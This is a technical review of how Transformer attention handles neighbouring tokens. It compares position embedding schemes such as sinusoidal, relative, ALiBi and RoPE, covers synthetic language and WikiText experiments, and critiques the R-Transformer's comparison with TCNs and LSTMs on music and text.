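Li and Cotterell trained five-layer Transformers with eight heads per layer on strings of up to 40 letters and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They compared global-only models, local-only models with windows of 1, 2 and 4, and hybrids in which half the heads were local. They ran each set-up with five random seeds at each of three learning rates. The table gives the best run's percentage accuracy on six patterns, using a window of 1 for the local and hybrid models. Guessing scores about 50% on these patterns.

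| Pattern | Operators needed | Global, NoPE | Local, NoPE | Hybrid, NoPE | Global, RoPE | Global, sinusoidal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a | P | 100.0 | 50.1 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Has a, later b | P | 100.0 | 71.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Ends in a | Y | 67.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 57.0 | 52.0 |
| Ends in ab | Y | 54.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 54.6 | 50.3 |
| Contains ab side by side | P and Y | 61.9 | 72.5 | 100.0 | 52.6 | 51.5 |
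| Is ab repeated | P and Y | 97.2 | 52.0 | 100.0 | 61.3 | 51.1 |

Without position embeddings, the results match the theory. Global-only models solve the patterns that need only P, local-only models solve those that need only Y, and hybrids solve all six. In their 2025 paper, Li and Cotterell had compared Transformers with an LSTM in a similar test. On strings defined by their last letter, the LSTM reached 100% and the best Transformer 64.8%. For this task, an LSTM only has to keep the latest letter in its hidden state.

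The global-only NoPE models did learn the local patterns at the lengths they trained on, so their low scores show a failure to extend a local rule to longer strings rather than an inability to use neighbouring letters. They classified every test string correctly up to an average length of 53 on "ends in *a*" and 61 on "contains ab side by side", and made errors only on longer strings. This is consistent with a model that recovers position from the mask well enough for 40 or 50 letters and then loses precision.

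Neither position embedding helped the global-only models. Adding RoPE lowered the best score on "ends in *a*" from 67.1% to 57.0%, and adding sinusoidal embeddings, which add to each token a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values for its position, lowered it to 52.0%. The impossibility proof covers only NoPE, so it can't explain these results. Barbero and colleagues proved that a head with RoPE can be a previous-token head at any fixed length, so suitable weights exist for strings of 500 letters, but training didn't produce them. The model with sinusoidal embeddings probably failed partly because it had never seen the patterns for positions far beyond 40.

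The limit proved for wider windows also rarely affects results on random strings. Local-only NoPE models with a window of 2 scored 99.7% on "ends in *a*", although they provably can't recognise it perfectly. The strings such a model gets wrong have to repeat in a particular way for a long stretch, which random strings rarely do. With RoPE, models with windows of 2 and 4 both scored 100%. Global-only models, by contrast, did badly on both ordinary and specially constructed test strings.

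### A small test on English

Li and Cotterell also trained language models on WikiText-2, about two million words of Wikipedia text. The models followed the design of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, and used learned, sinusoidal or rotary position embeddings. In the hybrids, half the heads were local, with windows ranging from 1 to 256.

The hybrid with a window of 1 did best with all three position embeddings. Compared with the global-only models, it lowered perplexity by 69.7, 15.2 and 11.5, depending on the embedding. Wider windows generally helped less, and the widest sometimes gave no improvement. Some models with only local heads also beat the global-only ones. Li and Cotterell suggest this may be because WikiText-2 depends more on short-range than long-range patterns.

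These large differences probably reflect what the models learned more than what attention can represent. Every model in the comparison had a position embedding, so the proved separation doesn't apply to any of them. A perplexity can fall by 69.7 only if it started above 70, which suggests that at least one global-only model had learned rather little from the small dataset. A built-in path to the preceding word is most useful then, because the model doesn't have to learn one from limited data. Li and Cotterell describe the experiment as a sanity check and warn that larger models, longer training or broader datasets could change the results.

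## What do position embeddings add, and why is the fix only partial?

A single attention head can't isolate the preceding token without position information, but nearly all Transformers in use have position embeddings, which make the attention score between two tokens depend on their positions. Methods differ in whether a given offset has the same effect everywhere in a sequence, whether they favour nearby tokens before training, and how much a head must still learn to attend to the preceding token.

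### Absolute position vectors

The original Transformer adds a vector pₜ to the token at position t before the first layer. Vaswani and colleagues filled it with sines and cosines:

p(t)₂ₘ = sin(ωₘt), p(t)₂ₘ₊₁ = cos(ωₘt), where ωₘ = 10000^(−2m/d)

Here d is the width of the token vectors, 512 in the original model, which gives 256 sine-cosine pairs. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. The alternative is to learn a vector for each position up to a maximum length. Vaswani and colleagues tried both and got nearly identical translation scores.

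Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-XL*, multiplied out the attention score to show what the added vectors do. If M is the product of the query and key matrices, the score before scaling is

xᵢᵀM xⱼ + xᵢᵀM pⱼ + pᵢᵀM xⱼ + pᵢᵀM pⱼ

The term xᵢᵀM xⱼ compares the two words, and pᵢᵀM pⱼ compares the two positions. The mixed terms compare a word with a position, so they can raise the score for particular pairings of word and place in the sequence.

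A previous-token head needs pᵢᵀM pⱼ to be largest when j = i − 1. With sinusoidal vectors, one matrix M can achieve this at every position, because moving forward one position rotates each sine–cosine pair by a fixed angle. If M reverses this rotation, the term becomes a sum of cos(ωₘ(i − j − 1)), which peaks at the preceding token. Vaswani and colleagues chose sinusoids because they expected this property to make relative positions easy to learn. With learned vectors, p₁₀ and p₁₁ are unrelated at the start of training, so a model with 1,024 positions has to learn to arrange 1,023 pairs of neighbours so that the same M works for all of them.

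Sinusoidal vectors for nearby positions are similar. *Momentum Attention* (2026) derives their dot product as the sum of cos(ωₘ(i − j)). With 512 coordinates, this is 256 for a position with itself, about 249 for positions one place apart, 174 for ten places and 112 for a hundred. But the derivation adds the vectors directly to the query and key, whereas in the original Transformer the matrix M comes between the two vectors in the dot product. A random M doesn't preserve their similarity, so before training, attention doesn't systematically favor nearby tokens.

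### Relative vectors and learned biases

Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, gave each offset its own learned vector and added it to the key:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · (kⱼ + a₍ⱼ₋ᵢ₎) / √d

All offsets beyond a limit K share the vector for K. The same vector a₋₁ applies to every neighbouring pair in every text, so a head that learns to use it at position 10 can also use it at position 500. Shaw and colleagues also added a second set of offset vectors to the values.

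"Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations" varied K, the distance at which offsets are clipped, in an English–German translation model without absolute positions. With K = 0, every offset has the same vector, so the model has no position information, and it scored 12.5 BLEU. The score was 25.5 with K = 1 and stayed at 25.8 or 25.9 from K = 2 to K = 256. At K = 1, all earlier words share one vector and all later words another, so attention can distinguish left from right but not near from far. Immediate neighbours first get their own vectors at K = 2, which raised the score by only 0.3. Translation may need little exact information about neighbours, or stacked layers may recover it from left and right, much as a causal model recovers position from its mask.

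Replacing sinusoidal position vectors with relative ones raised the English–German translation test score from 26.5 to 26.8 in a base model and from 27.9 to 29.2 in a bigger one. Using both together gave no further benefit.

Dai and colleagues needed relative positions for a different reason. Transformer-XL processes long texts in segments and keeps the vectors it computed for the previous segment. With absolute positions, the third token of the old segment and the third token of the new one would have the same position vector. They therefore replaced the four terms above with

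qᵢ · kⱼ + qᵢ · W R₍ᵢ₋ⱼ₎ + u · kⱼ + v · W R₍ᵢ₋ⱼ₎

R₍ᵢ₋ⱼ₎ is a sinusoidal vector for the distance, W is a learned matrix, and u and v are learned vectors that don't depend on the query. The term v · W R₍ᵢ₋ⱼ₎ adds a bonus or penalty that depends only on the distance, not on the words. On the Wikipedia dataset WikiText-103, with the segment memory turned off and the training loss kept the same, perplexity was 30.97 with sinusoidal absolute vectors, 30.50 with Shaw and colleagues' vectors and 30.10 with the new scheme. The best and worst results differ by about 0.03 nats per token.

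T5, a Google language model, uses a simpler device, which *Multiplicative Position-aware Transformer Models for Language Understanding* (2021) sets beside Shaw and colleagues' formula. It adds one learned number per offset to the score. Apart from a difference in scaling, this gives

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + b₍ᵢ₋ⱼ₎

This is the log prior from Litman and Guo's formula, except that training has to find the prior. A single nonzero bias is enough to focus a head on the preceding token. If b₁ is 9.1 and the other biases are zero, a head whose word scores are all equal puts 0.9 of its weight on the preceding token out of 1,024.

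### A fixed penalty for distance

ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", is the penalty that Wu and colleagues analysed and that did best in Haviv and colleagues' comparison:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d − m(i − j)

Each head has its own m, fixed before training. This is the only scheme here that favours near tokens from the start. If all the word scores are equal and the sequence is long, a token r places back gets a weight of (1 − e⁻ᵐ)e⁻ᵐʳ. For m = 0.5, the current token gets 0.39, the preceding one 0.24 and the one before that 0.14. These weights hardly change whether 100 or 100,000 tokens are visible, so the penalty removes the dilution described earlier.

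However, it doesn't produce a previous-token head. The current token always gets more weight than the preceding one, whose share peaks at a quarter, when m = 0.69. To concentrate on the preceding token, the head must also learn to give the current token a low score. In the first layer, that score can depend only on which words the tokens are, so when the same word appears twice in a row, the preceding token gets a low score too.

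### Rotary position embedding

RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Barbero and colleagues use the standard frequencies, which have the same form as the sinusoidal ones:

ωₖ = 10000^(−2(k−1)/d), for k = 1, …, d/2

Here d is the width of a query or key. When the head takes the dot product, the two rotations partly cancel and leave only their difference. If φₖ is the angle from the query's k-th pair to the key's before rotation, and r = i − j is the offset, then

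sᵢⱼ = (1/√d) Σₖ |qᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾| |kⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾| cos(φₖ − ωₖr)

The same query and key therefore get the same score at the same offset anywhere in the sequence. Which offset gets the highest score depends on the angles φₖ, which come from learned matrices.

| Scheme | Same offset treated alike everywhere? | Near tokens favoured before training? | What a previous-token head must learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute vectors | No | No | A match between each position and the one before it |
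| Sinusoidal vectors | Only if training finds a suitable matrix | No | A matrix that turns positions back by one step |
| Shaw and colleagues | Yes, up to the limit K | No | A vector for one place back, and queries that match it |
| Transformer-XL | Yes | No | A v and W whose product with R peaks at distance 1 |
| T5 bias | Yes | No | One large number |
| ALiBi | Yes | Yes | A low score for the current token |
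| RoPE | Yes | No | Queries and keys that line up one step apart |

### Building a previous-token head with RoPE

Barbero and colleagues' Theorem 5.3 shows that a single RoPE head can be a previous-token head at any fixed length. Their construction gives every token the same query, ψ, and the same key, ψ turned forward by one step. At position i, RoPE turns the query by i steps and the preceding token's key by i − 1 steps, so the key's extra step lines it up with the query. No other key lines up with the query, so lengthening ψ pushes the preceding token's attention weight towards 1.

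In the formula above, φₖ = ωₖ, so each pair contributes cos(ωₖ(r − 1)) times its size. The proof works with a single frequency because, at 1 radian per token, r = 1 is the only whole-number offset where the cosine is exactly 1. Other offsets come close, though. The cosine falls to 0.54 at r = 2, then climbs back to 0.96 at r = 7. At r = 45, after almost exactly seven full turns, it is 0.9998. The preceding token would need a score of about 14,000 to get nine times the weight of the token at r = 45.

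Slower frequencies remove the false peaks:

| Offset r | 1 radian per token | 0.5 radians | 0.25 radians | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 1 (preceding token) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.99 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 14 | 0.91 | 0.98 | −0.99 | 0.30 |
| 26 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The frequency of 0.5 cancels the peak at r = 7, and 0.25 cancels the one at r = 14. All three frequencies line up again at r = 26, where a fourth frequency of 0.125 would contribute −1.00. The slower frequencies do little to separate the preceding token from the tokens on either side of it, which still reach 80% of its score. To get nine times the combined attention weight of just those two tokens, the preceding token needs a score of about 14.

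Scores in Gemma 7B are this large. Barbero and colleagues measured its first-layer previous-token head on seven tokens of a sample text. The preceding token scored between 14 and 35, which was 11 to 30 more than the current token. By the earlier calculation, a margin of 9.1 over every other token is enough to give one token among 1,024 a weight of 0.9.

Barbero and colleagues describe what Gemma learned as strikingly similar to their construction, but their measurements support this only in part. In a neighbouring head that attends to the current token, scores reached 70–81% of the maximum possible for queries and keys of that length, so the queries and keys were closely aligned. In the previous-token head, scores reached only 18–45%. The researchers expected scores in this head to fall further below the maximum, because it has to learn a separate rotation for every pair of coordinates.

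The construction also requires all words to share one query and one key, so the head can't respond to what the words are. Another head in Gemma 7B combines position with content. It attends to the preceding token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. A preceding apostrophe gets a score of about 7, the start marker about 2, and everything else less. Fast frequencies pick out the token one place back, while a slow one separates the start marker from the other tokens.

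### Does RoPE favour nearby tokens?

Su and colleagues, who introduced RoPE, argued that it makes attention decay with distance, and others still describe it this way, including *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026). *CoCA* (2023) writes out the argument as an upper bound:

|s(r)| ≤ maxₖ |hₖ₊₁ − hₖ| · Σₖ |Sₖ₊₁(r)|

Each hₖ combines one pair of query coordinates with the matching pair of key coordinates. Sₖ(r) is the sum of the first k rotations at offset r. The sum of |Sₖ(r)| over k tends to fall as r grows, which lowers the limit on the score's absolute value. The score itself can still rise or fall within that limit, so a strongly negative score can even increase as the token gets further away.

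Barbero and colleagues proved two results that contradict the idea that attention scores generally decay with distance. For any non-zero query and any distance, there is a key that gets its highest score at exactly that distance (Proposition 3.1). If queries and keys are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, their expected score is zero at every distance (Proposition 3.2). In simulations, scores decayed when every coordinate of every query and key was 1, but not when the vectors were random. Repeating one random query and one random key along the whole sequence also produced no clear decay, so the query and key have to point the same way as well as stay constant.

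Wu and colleagues do find a decay with distance within a layer, but under conditions close to this exception. They analyse a single slowly rotating pair of coordinates and call the decay significantly smaller than a distance penalty's. At 1/10,000 of a radian per token, an aligned pair loses only 0.5% of its score over 1,000 tokens. Across layers, the causal mask favours early tokens, which works against even this small decay. So RoPE allows a preference for neighbours and can produce a weak one in special cases, but a strong preference has to come from training.

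### How much of RoPE's benefit is local?

When Barbero and colleagues compared Gemma models with NoPE and RoPE, they also trained versions in which only some of the frequencies rotate. They trained each model on about 42 billion tokens from either Wikipedia or FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. The table gives validation perplexity.

| Frequencies that rotate | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
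|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| Fastest quarter (0.25-RoPE) | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Fastest three quarters (0.75-RoPE) | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest three quarters | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| All (RoPE) | 4.463 | 6.443 |

The fastest quarter of RoPE's frequencies alone gives about four fifths of RoPE's full gain on Wikipedia and two thirds on FlanV2, measured in nats. These frequencies complete a full turn about every 6 to 60 tokens, so they suit marking short distances. This suggests that much of what RoPE adds is local.

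Yet removing the same quarter did almost no harm. That leaves 0.1 radians per token as the fastest frequency, and offsets 1 and 2 then differ by only 0.5% of the score, so a sharp previous-token head built as above would need scores of nearly 600. The model evidently works without one, perhaps because attention spread over a few recent tokens is good enough, or because several layers together can locate the previous token. Barbero and colleagues conclude from the table that the slowest frequencies are the ones to remove, since coordinates that never rotate can match words reliably at any distance. The three best Wikipedia results differ by at most 0.005 nats, which is too little to support strong conclusions.

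### Where the "limited effects" claim comes from

Wang and colleagues justified adding recurrence to the Transformer partly by stating that position embeddings "have limited effects". They cited two papers from 2018, neither of which tested what happens without position embeddings.

In *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention*, Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues (2018) trained a 64-layer causal Transformer on Wikipedia text. They suspected that position information added only before the first layer might get lost over so many layers, so they gave every layer its own table of learned position vectors. In one ablation, they replaced these tables with the usual sinusoidal vectors before the first layer. The paper lists this as the model without "positional embeddings", although it still received position information. The score worsened by only 0.007 bits per character, from 1.062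 to 1.069, which shows that learned vectors at every layer are hardly better than sinusoidal vectors before the first.

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) includes no ablation of position embeddings. Its model applies the same layer repeatedly and adds sinusoidal vectors for position and step number each time. The paper's closest evidence that position embeddings are only a partial fix is a test in which models trained to copy strings of 40 digits had to copy strings of 400. A standard Transformer got 53% of the characters right, an LSTM 45% and the Universal Transformer 91%. For this test, the Universal Transformer was trained with position numbers that started from random offsets, to encourage it to rely on relative positions. The experiment shows that a standard Transformer can fail beyond the lengths it trained on. It provides no evidence of a weakness on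 neighbouring tokens, and the LSTM, which has a built-in preference for them, got fewer characters right than the standard Transformer.

*Language Modeling with Deep Transformers* (2019) reports that deep causal language models need no explicit position encoding to perform at their best. This fits the later finding that such models recover position from the causal mask, and it applies only to models with a mask. In Shaw and colleagues' translation model, whose encoder has no such mask, removing position information halved the BLEU score.

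Wang and colleagues also argue that a few nearby tokens must compete with many distant ones, and this argument doesn't depend on these citations. At the start of training, most position embeddings don't remove this competition.

### Absolute and relative embeddings on synthetic grammars

An artificial language gives a cleaner comparison, because its exact probabilities are known. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generated strings of up to 729 symbols from grammars with seven levels. Each symbol at one level expands into two or three at the next, down to the digits 1, 2 and 3. The strings are ambiguous, so a reader can't tell from a few neighbouring digits which larger unit they belong to.

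They trained models the size of GPT-2 small with either learned absolute, relative or rotary position embeddings. They also trained two deliberately limited variants. In one, attention depended only on the distance between tokens. In the other, each head took a fixed, uniform average over a window of past tokens, and the window length varied between heads. They measured how far each model's next-symbol probabilities were from the true ones using the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The results below are for an easy grammar and the hardest one.

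| Attention | Easy grammar | Hardest grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute embedding | 0.00008 | 0.00455 |
| Relative embedding | 0.00011 | 0.00043 |
| RoPE | 0.00009 | 0.00060 |
| Distance only | 0.00009 | 0.00093 |
| Fixed uniform averages | 0.00004 | 0.00112 |

The absolute model did as well as the others on the easy grammar, but on the hardest one its error was about ten times that of the relative model and four times that of the model with fixed averages, which can't learn where to attend. The journal version, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), presents the weakness of absolute embeddings and the surprising effectiveness of uniform attention as corollary findings.

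When Allen-Zhu and Li inspected an absolute model trained on one of these grammars, they found that its attention weights still depended mainly on the distance between tokens. Some heads concentrated on short distances and others on long ones. A model can therefore learn relative patterns from absolute vectors, but on hard grammars the absolute model predicted less accurately than models that had those patterns built in.

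The extra error may not have come from local structure, however. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested how well a linear classifier could recover the grammatical units from each model's last layer. On the hardest grammar, it recovered 100% of units two or three digits long from both the absolute and the relative model. For units of four to nine digits, the figures were 97.6% and 97.5%. A clear gap appeared only for the largest units, which span dozens of digits or more, with 85.9% for the absolute model and 93.5% for the relative one. In this experiment, the absolute embedding seems to have hurt the model's ability to combine small units into large ones more than its ability to recognize the small units.

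### Position information is not a preference

Most of the schemes encode token positions without making attention favor nearby tokens. Haviv and colleagues' results suggest that this preference matters, because learned position vectors barely improved on NoPE, while ALiBi, which favors nearby tokens, improved on it by 0.046 nats per token. But ALiBi also treats a given offset the same way at every position, so its preference for nearby tokens may not explain the whole gain. Dai and colleagues gained about 0.03 nats from relative positions without any such preference, though with a different model and dataset.

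Having position information also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Li and Cotterell's global-only RoPE models, for example, failed on "ends in *a*" in long strings.

### What local mixing costs

A head that puts nearly all its weight on the preceding token can't do much else at the same position. In the original Transformer, it also passes on only 64 numbers from that token's 512-number vector, so copying the whole vector would take all eight heads in a layer. One head has about 131,000 parameters, counting its query, key and value matrices and its share of the output matrix. A depthwise convolution of width 3 over the same 512 channels has 1,536, and it uses every channel of the two preceding tokens.

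This matters more in small models. Barbero and colleagues point out only two purely positional heads among the 16 in the first layer of Gemma 7B, which has more than 400 heads in total. One of the two attends to the current token, which duplicates what the residual connection does, and they suggest this might be a flaw of training. A three-layer model with eight heads per layer has only 24 heads, so each head used for neighbours is about 4% of the total.

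RoPE has another drawback because position and content share the same coordinates. Fast rotations help heads that attend by position, but they disrupt any content match between words at varying distances. In most of Gemma 7B's heads, the coordinates that rotate fastest are small in both queries and keys, so they contribute little to the attention score. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) raises the same concern about retrieving information from far back in a text.

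### What a fixed preference costs

With a built-in distance penalty, a model would not have to learn to favour nearby tokens, but the penalty applies even when the relevant word is far away. In an ALiBi head with m = 0.5, a token 100 places back loses 50 points from its attention score, while the current token loses none. A strong match worth 8 points, as in the earlier example of an aligned query and key, offsets the penalty only up to 16 tokens back. With m = 0.004, the same match offsets it up to 2,000 tokens back, but the preceding token then has almost no advantage over other nearby tokens. ALiBi therefore gives different heads different values of m, which fixes the number of local heads before training.

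Perplexity on ordinary text is a poor test of how well a model recalls a particular word from far back, because the nearest words supply so much of the information needed for prediction. ALiBi's good result in Haviv and colleagues' comparison therefore shows that favoring near tokens helps average prediction, but it doesn't show how well the model recalls distant words.

RoPE has no fixed penalty for distance, but distance eventually disrupts its matches too. Barbero and colleagues prove (Theorem 6.1) that a head with a single frequency cannot reliably find a particular token by its content in a long enough sequence, because some arrangement of the tokens always leaves the target rotated out of line with the query. In Gemma 7B's apostrophe head, the slow frequency that picks out the start marker rotates by about a quarter of a circle over the model's 8,000-token context, so the match survives.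 It would not survive a much longer context, which may be why Llama 3, with a context of 128,000 tokens, uses a base of 500,000 instead of 10,000 to slow the rotations.

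## What did the first direct comparisons on text and music show?

With most position embeddings, a Transformer has to learn from its data that nearby tokens matter. In 2019, Wang and colleagues tested how well small Transformers learn this on text and music. They compared the scores with results that Bai and colleagues had published a year earlier for convolutional and recurrent networks.

### Convolution against recurrence

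Bai and colleagues asked whether recurrent networks should be the default choice for sequences. They compared a TCN with a plain recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM on eleven tests, including two music collections and five text tasks. They changed little in the TCN from test to test except its depth and filter width. They kept the recurrent networks about the same size as the TCN and searched over their learning rates, dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training to limit overfitting) and other settings.

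The TCN had the best score on nine of the eleven tests. A GRU did slightly better on an artificial addition task, and the LSTM did clearly better at predicting words in the Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words of newspaper text.

Bai and colleagues attributed much of the TCN's success to long memory, not to better modelling of neighbouring tokens. In one test, a network read ten digits and had to repeat them after a set number of steps. The TCN got every digit right at every delay. The LSTM's accuracy fell below 20% before the delay reached 50 steps, and the GRU's did so before it reached 200. Guessing would give 12.5%. So a win for the TCN doesn't by itself show that a task depends on local structure.

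The study included no Transformer. Bai and colleagues also warned that their recurrent networks were generic and that specialised models did better on several of the tasks. One such model scored better on the music collections, which they thought was probably due to regularisation (dropout and similar measures), because the collections are small.

### A recurrent network under each attention layer

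Wang and colleagues designed the R-Transformer to combine the strengths of recurrence and attention. It uses a recurrent network only for short stretches and attention for everything else.

The recurrent part is called LocalRNN. For each position t, it reads a window of M tokens that ends at t:

h(t) = LocalRNN(x(t − M + 1), …, x(t))

The paper's formula starts the window at t − M − 1, which would make it M + 2 tokens long. But according to the paper's text, the window is M tokens long and M − 1 placeholders come before the sequence, so the first index must be t − M + 1.

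At each position, LocalRNN starts over, processes the M tokens ending there and keeps only the last hidden state. With M = 3 and the phrase "the old can opener", it processes "the old can" to produce the vector for "can", then starts over and processes "old can opener" to produce the vector for "opener". The windows don't depend on one another, so a GPU can process all of them at once. LocalRNN therefore needs only M consecutive steps, while an ordinary recurrent network needs one for each token in the sequence. In total, though, LocalRNN does about M times as many updates.

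Each layer of the R-Transformer applies LocalRNN, then attention over all earlier positions, then a feed-forward network, with a residual connection around each. Because every layer has its own LocalRNN, the local reach grows with depth. With M = 3, three layers reach six positions back through LocalRNN alone, the same distance as three ordinary convolutions of width 3.

This design avoids the difficulties a single attention head has with neighbouring tokens. The vector for "can" already differs between "the old can" and "old the can" when attention receives it, so no head has to find the preceding token. Wang and colleagues therefore left out position embeddings, arguing that sliding the window along the sequence also captures global order. It does so only partly, because two identical phrases in different places produce identical LocalRNN vectors once the phrase fills the window. In the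 first layer, only the causal mask can then help the model tell the earlier phrase from the later one.

The study is a preprint. Some indexes list it as a 2020 paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), but ICLR's own list for that year doesn't include it. Wang and colleagues ask readers of their code page to cite the preprint.

### The results

Wang and colleagues used four tests from the earlier study. In pixel-by-pixel MNIST, a model reads an image of a handwritten digit as a row of 784 pixels and names the digit. The Nottingham test uses British and American folk tunes encoded as frames, with 694 tunes for training. The other two use the Penn Treebank, one with 5.1 million characters of training text and the other with 888,000 words.

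| Test | Measure | LSTM | TCN | Transformer | R-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-by-pixel MNIST | Accuracy, % (higher is better) | 87.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| Nottingham | NLL per frame | 3.29 | 3.07 | 3.34 | 2.37 |
| Penn Treebank, characters | Bits per character | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.24 |
| Penn Treebank, words | Perplexity | 78.93 | 88.68 | 122.37 | 84.38 |

Wang and colleagues trained the two Transformers and copied the LSTM and TCN scores from Bai and colleagues. The Transformers' character-level scores are presumably in bits, like the copied ones, since part of the code comes from the TCN implementation.

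The R-Transformer beat the standard Transformer on every test. It made half as many errors on MNIST, and its perplexity on words was 31% lower. On Nottingham, its loss was 0.97 nats per frame lower, which means it gave the notes that came next about 2.6 times the probability, on a geometric average. The R-Transformer also had the best score of any model on three tests, while the LSTM had the best on words. On MNIST, however, the R-Transformer led the TCN by only about ten of the 10,000 test images, too few to rank the two.

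Wang and colleagues concluded that Transformers do well when a task depends on distant positions, as MNIST does, but that their performance can drop dramatically when a sequence has strong local structure, as music and language do. For music, they only suspected this explanation. The notes in one frame usually resemble those in the frame before, so a model that gave too little weight to the previous frame would certainly do worse. But low scores on such data don't prove that the Transformer gave that frame too little weight.

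### Do the rankings follow locality?

The LSTM beat the Transformer on music by only 0.05 nats per frame. Bai and colleagues also reported 3.46 for the GRU and 4.05 for the plain recurrent network, both worse than the Transformer's 3.34, although both networks process the latest frame most directly. If a weakness on neighbouring tokens had held the Transformer back, the recurrent networks should have beaten it comfortably. The plain recurrent network's poor score is weak evidence about the value of locality, because such networks are hard to train for other reasons, but it does show that the rankings reflect several effects.

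The models rank differently again on text. On characters, the Transformer did slightly better than the plain recurrent network, at 1.45 bits per character against 1.48, but worse than the GRU and LSTM. On words, it did worse than even the plain recurrent network, with a perplexity of 122.37 against 114.50, although Wang and colleagues describe the word-level results as similar to the character-level ones apart from the LSTM's win.

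The R-Transformer's lead on music is also hard to explain by locality alone. It beat the TCN by 0.70 nats, while the TCN beat the Transformer by 0.27. A Transformer that only caught up on local structure might be expected to score about as well as the TCN. Wang and colleagues argue that the TCN tends to ignore order within its filters, but this explanation rests on their mistaken view of convolution. Combining local processing with global attention may work better than either alone. The extra capacity and different training set-up may also have contributed.

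Wang and colleagues attribute the Transformer's 0.8-point deficit to the TCN on MNIST to its weakness on local structure. But adjacent pixels in the image aren't always close together in the sequence. The pixel to the left is one step back, while the pixel directly above is 28 steps back. Bai and colleagues had also run a version of the test with the pixels shuffled into the same random order for every image. This destroys the local structure, yet the TCN still scored 97.2%, only 1.8 points less than before, compared with 87.3% for the GRU and 85.7% for the LSTM. Most of the TCN's success on this task evidently doesn't depend on adjacent pixels. If locality explained its lead over the Transformer, the lead should shrink or vanish on shuffled pixels, but Wang and colleagues report no Transformer result for that version.

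### Size, tuning and the missing controls

The Transformer, LSTM and TCN were least equal in size on word-level text. The Transformer had three layers of width 128, while the LSTM had three of width 700 and the TCN had four of width 600. Wang and colleagues don't give parameter counts, but we can estimate them from the dimensions. A Transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights if its feed-forward network is four times as wide as its token vectors, as in the original model, so three layers of width 128 have about 0.6 million. A table of vectors for 10,000 words adds 1.3 million, or twice that if the model uses separate tables for input and output. The Transformer therefore had between two and three million parameters in total, compared with about 13 million for the networks of Bai and colleagues.

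Model size explains the other results less well. By the same estimate, the Transformer had about 0.9 million weights in its layers on Nottingham, where the rival networks had about a million in total. On characters, it had about 9 million, while the rivals had about 3 million. That may have been too many for five million characters of text, but the Transformer's poor score there is unlikely to be due to too little capacity.

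The comparison between the two Transformers is fairer. They had the same width and the same number of layers and heads, and Wang and colleagues chose the learning rate for each from the same set of values. But LocalRNN adds weights to each layer. A GRU of width d has about 6d² weights, which would make each layer 50% larger. An LSTM would make it two thirds larger, and a plain recurrent network one sixth larger. LocalRNN also makes each layer deeper, since a token passes through up to M recurrent steps before it reaches attention.

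Running LocalRNN with M = 1 would separate these effects. It would keep all its weights but read only the current token, so any remaining gain could not come from neighbouring tokens. The paper doesn't report this run. It also doesn't compare different values of M or state which values it used, so we can't tell how far back the useful information lay.

The experiment also changed two things at once, because the R-Transformer adds LocalRNN and removes the position embedding. A Transformer with relative positions, such as Shaw and colleagues' 2018 model, was the natural baseline, but none of the four comparisons includes one. Such a model might have closed part of the gap without any recurrence. The tables also don't show how much scores varied between training runs, which matters most for the small differences.

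### Transformer-XL on the same words

In January 2019, half a year before the R-Transformer preprint, Dai and colleagues reported a test perplexity of 54.5 for Transformer-XL on Penn Treebank words. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the word-level result exposed a limit of attention. Wang and colleagues cite the Transformer-XL paper as evidence that good position embeddings take effort to design, but leave its score out of their comparison.

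| Model | Parameters | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Wang and colleagues) | 2–3 million (estimate) | 122.4 |
| TCN (Bai and colleagues) | 13 million | 88.7 |
| R-Transformer | 2–4 million (estimate) | 84.4 |
| LSTM (Bai and colleagues) | 13 million | 78.9 |
| AWD-LSTM | 24 million | 58.8 |
| Skip-LSTM with tuned dropout | 24 million | 55.3 |
| Transformer-XL | 24 million | 54.5 |

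AWD-LSTM and the skip-LSTM are heavily regularised recurrent models that Dai and colleagues list for comparison. Transformer-XL beats the better of them by only 0.014 nats per word, and another LSTM reached a perplexity of 54.4 after a second stage of training. These results are best read as a tie between well-tuned attention and well-tuned recurrence, on a dataset small enough to favour a model with the right inductive bias.

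The two LSTMs also show how much size and tuning can affect scores on this dataset. The skip-LSTM's loss is 0.36 nats per word lower than that of Bai and colleagues' LSTM, almost the same as the 0.37 drop from adding LocalRNN to the Transformer. A gap between two models on the Penn Treebank is therefore weak evidence about their architectures unless both were sized and tuned with similar care.

Transformer-XL was about ten times as large as Wang and colleagues' baseline and added relative positions and a segment memory. Dai and colleagues also trained it with variational dropout, which switches off the same units at every position in a sequence, and averaged its weights over the course of training. They credited proper regularisation for the result but ran no ablations on this dataset, so the contribution of each change is unknown. None of the changes added a recurrent network that reads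 the last few tokens. The segment memory, which Dai and colleagues call "recurrence", mainly lets the model attend further back.

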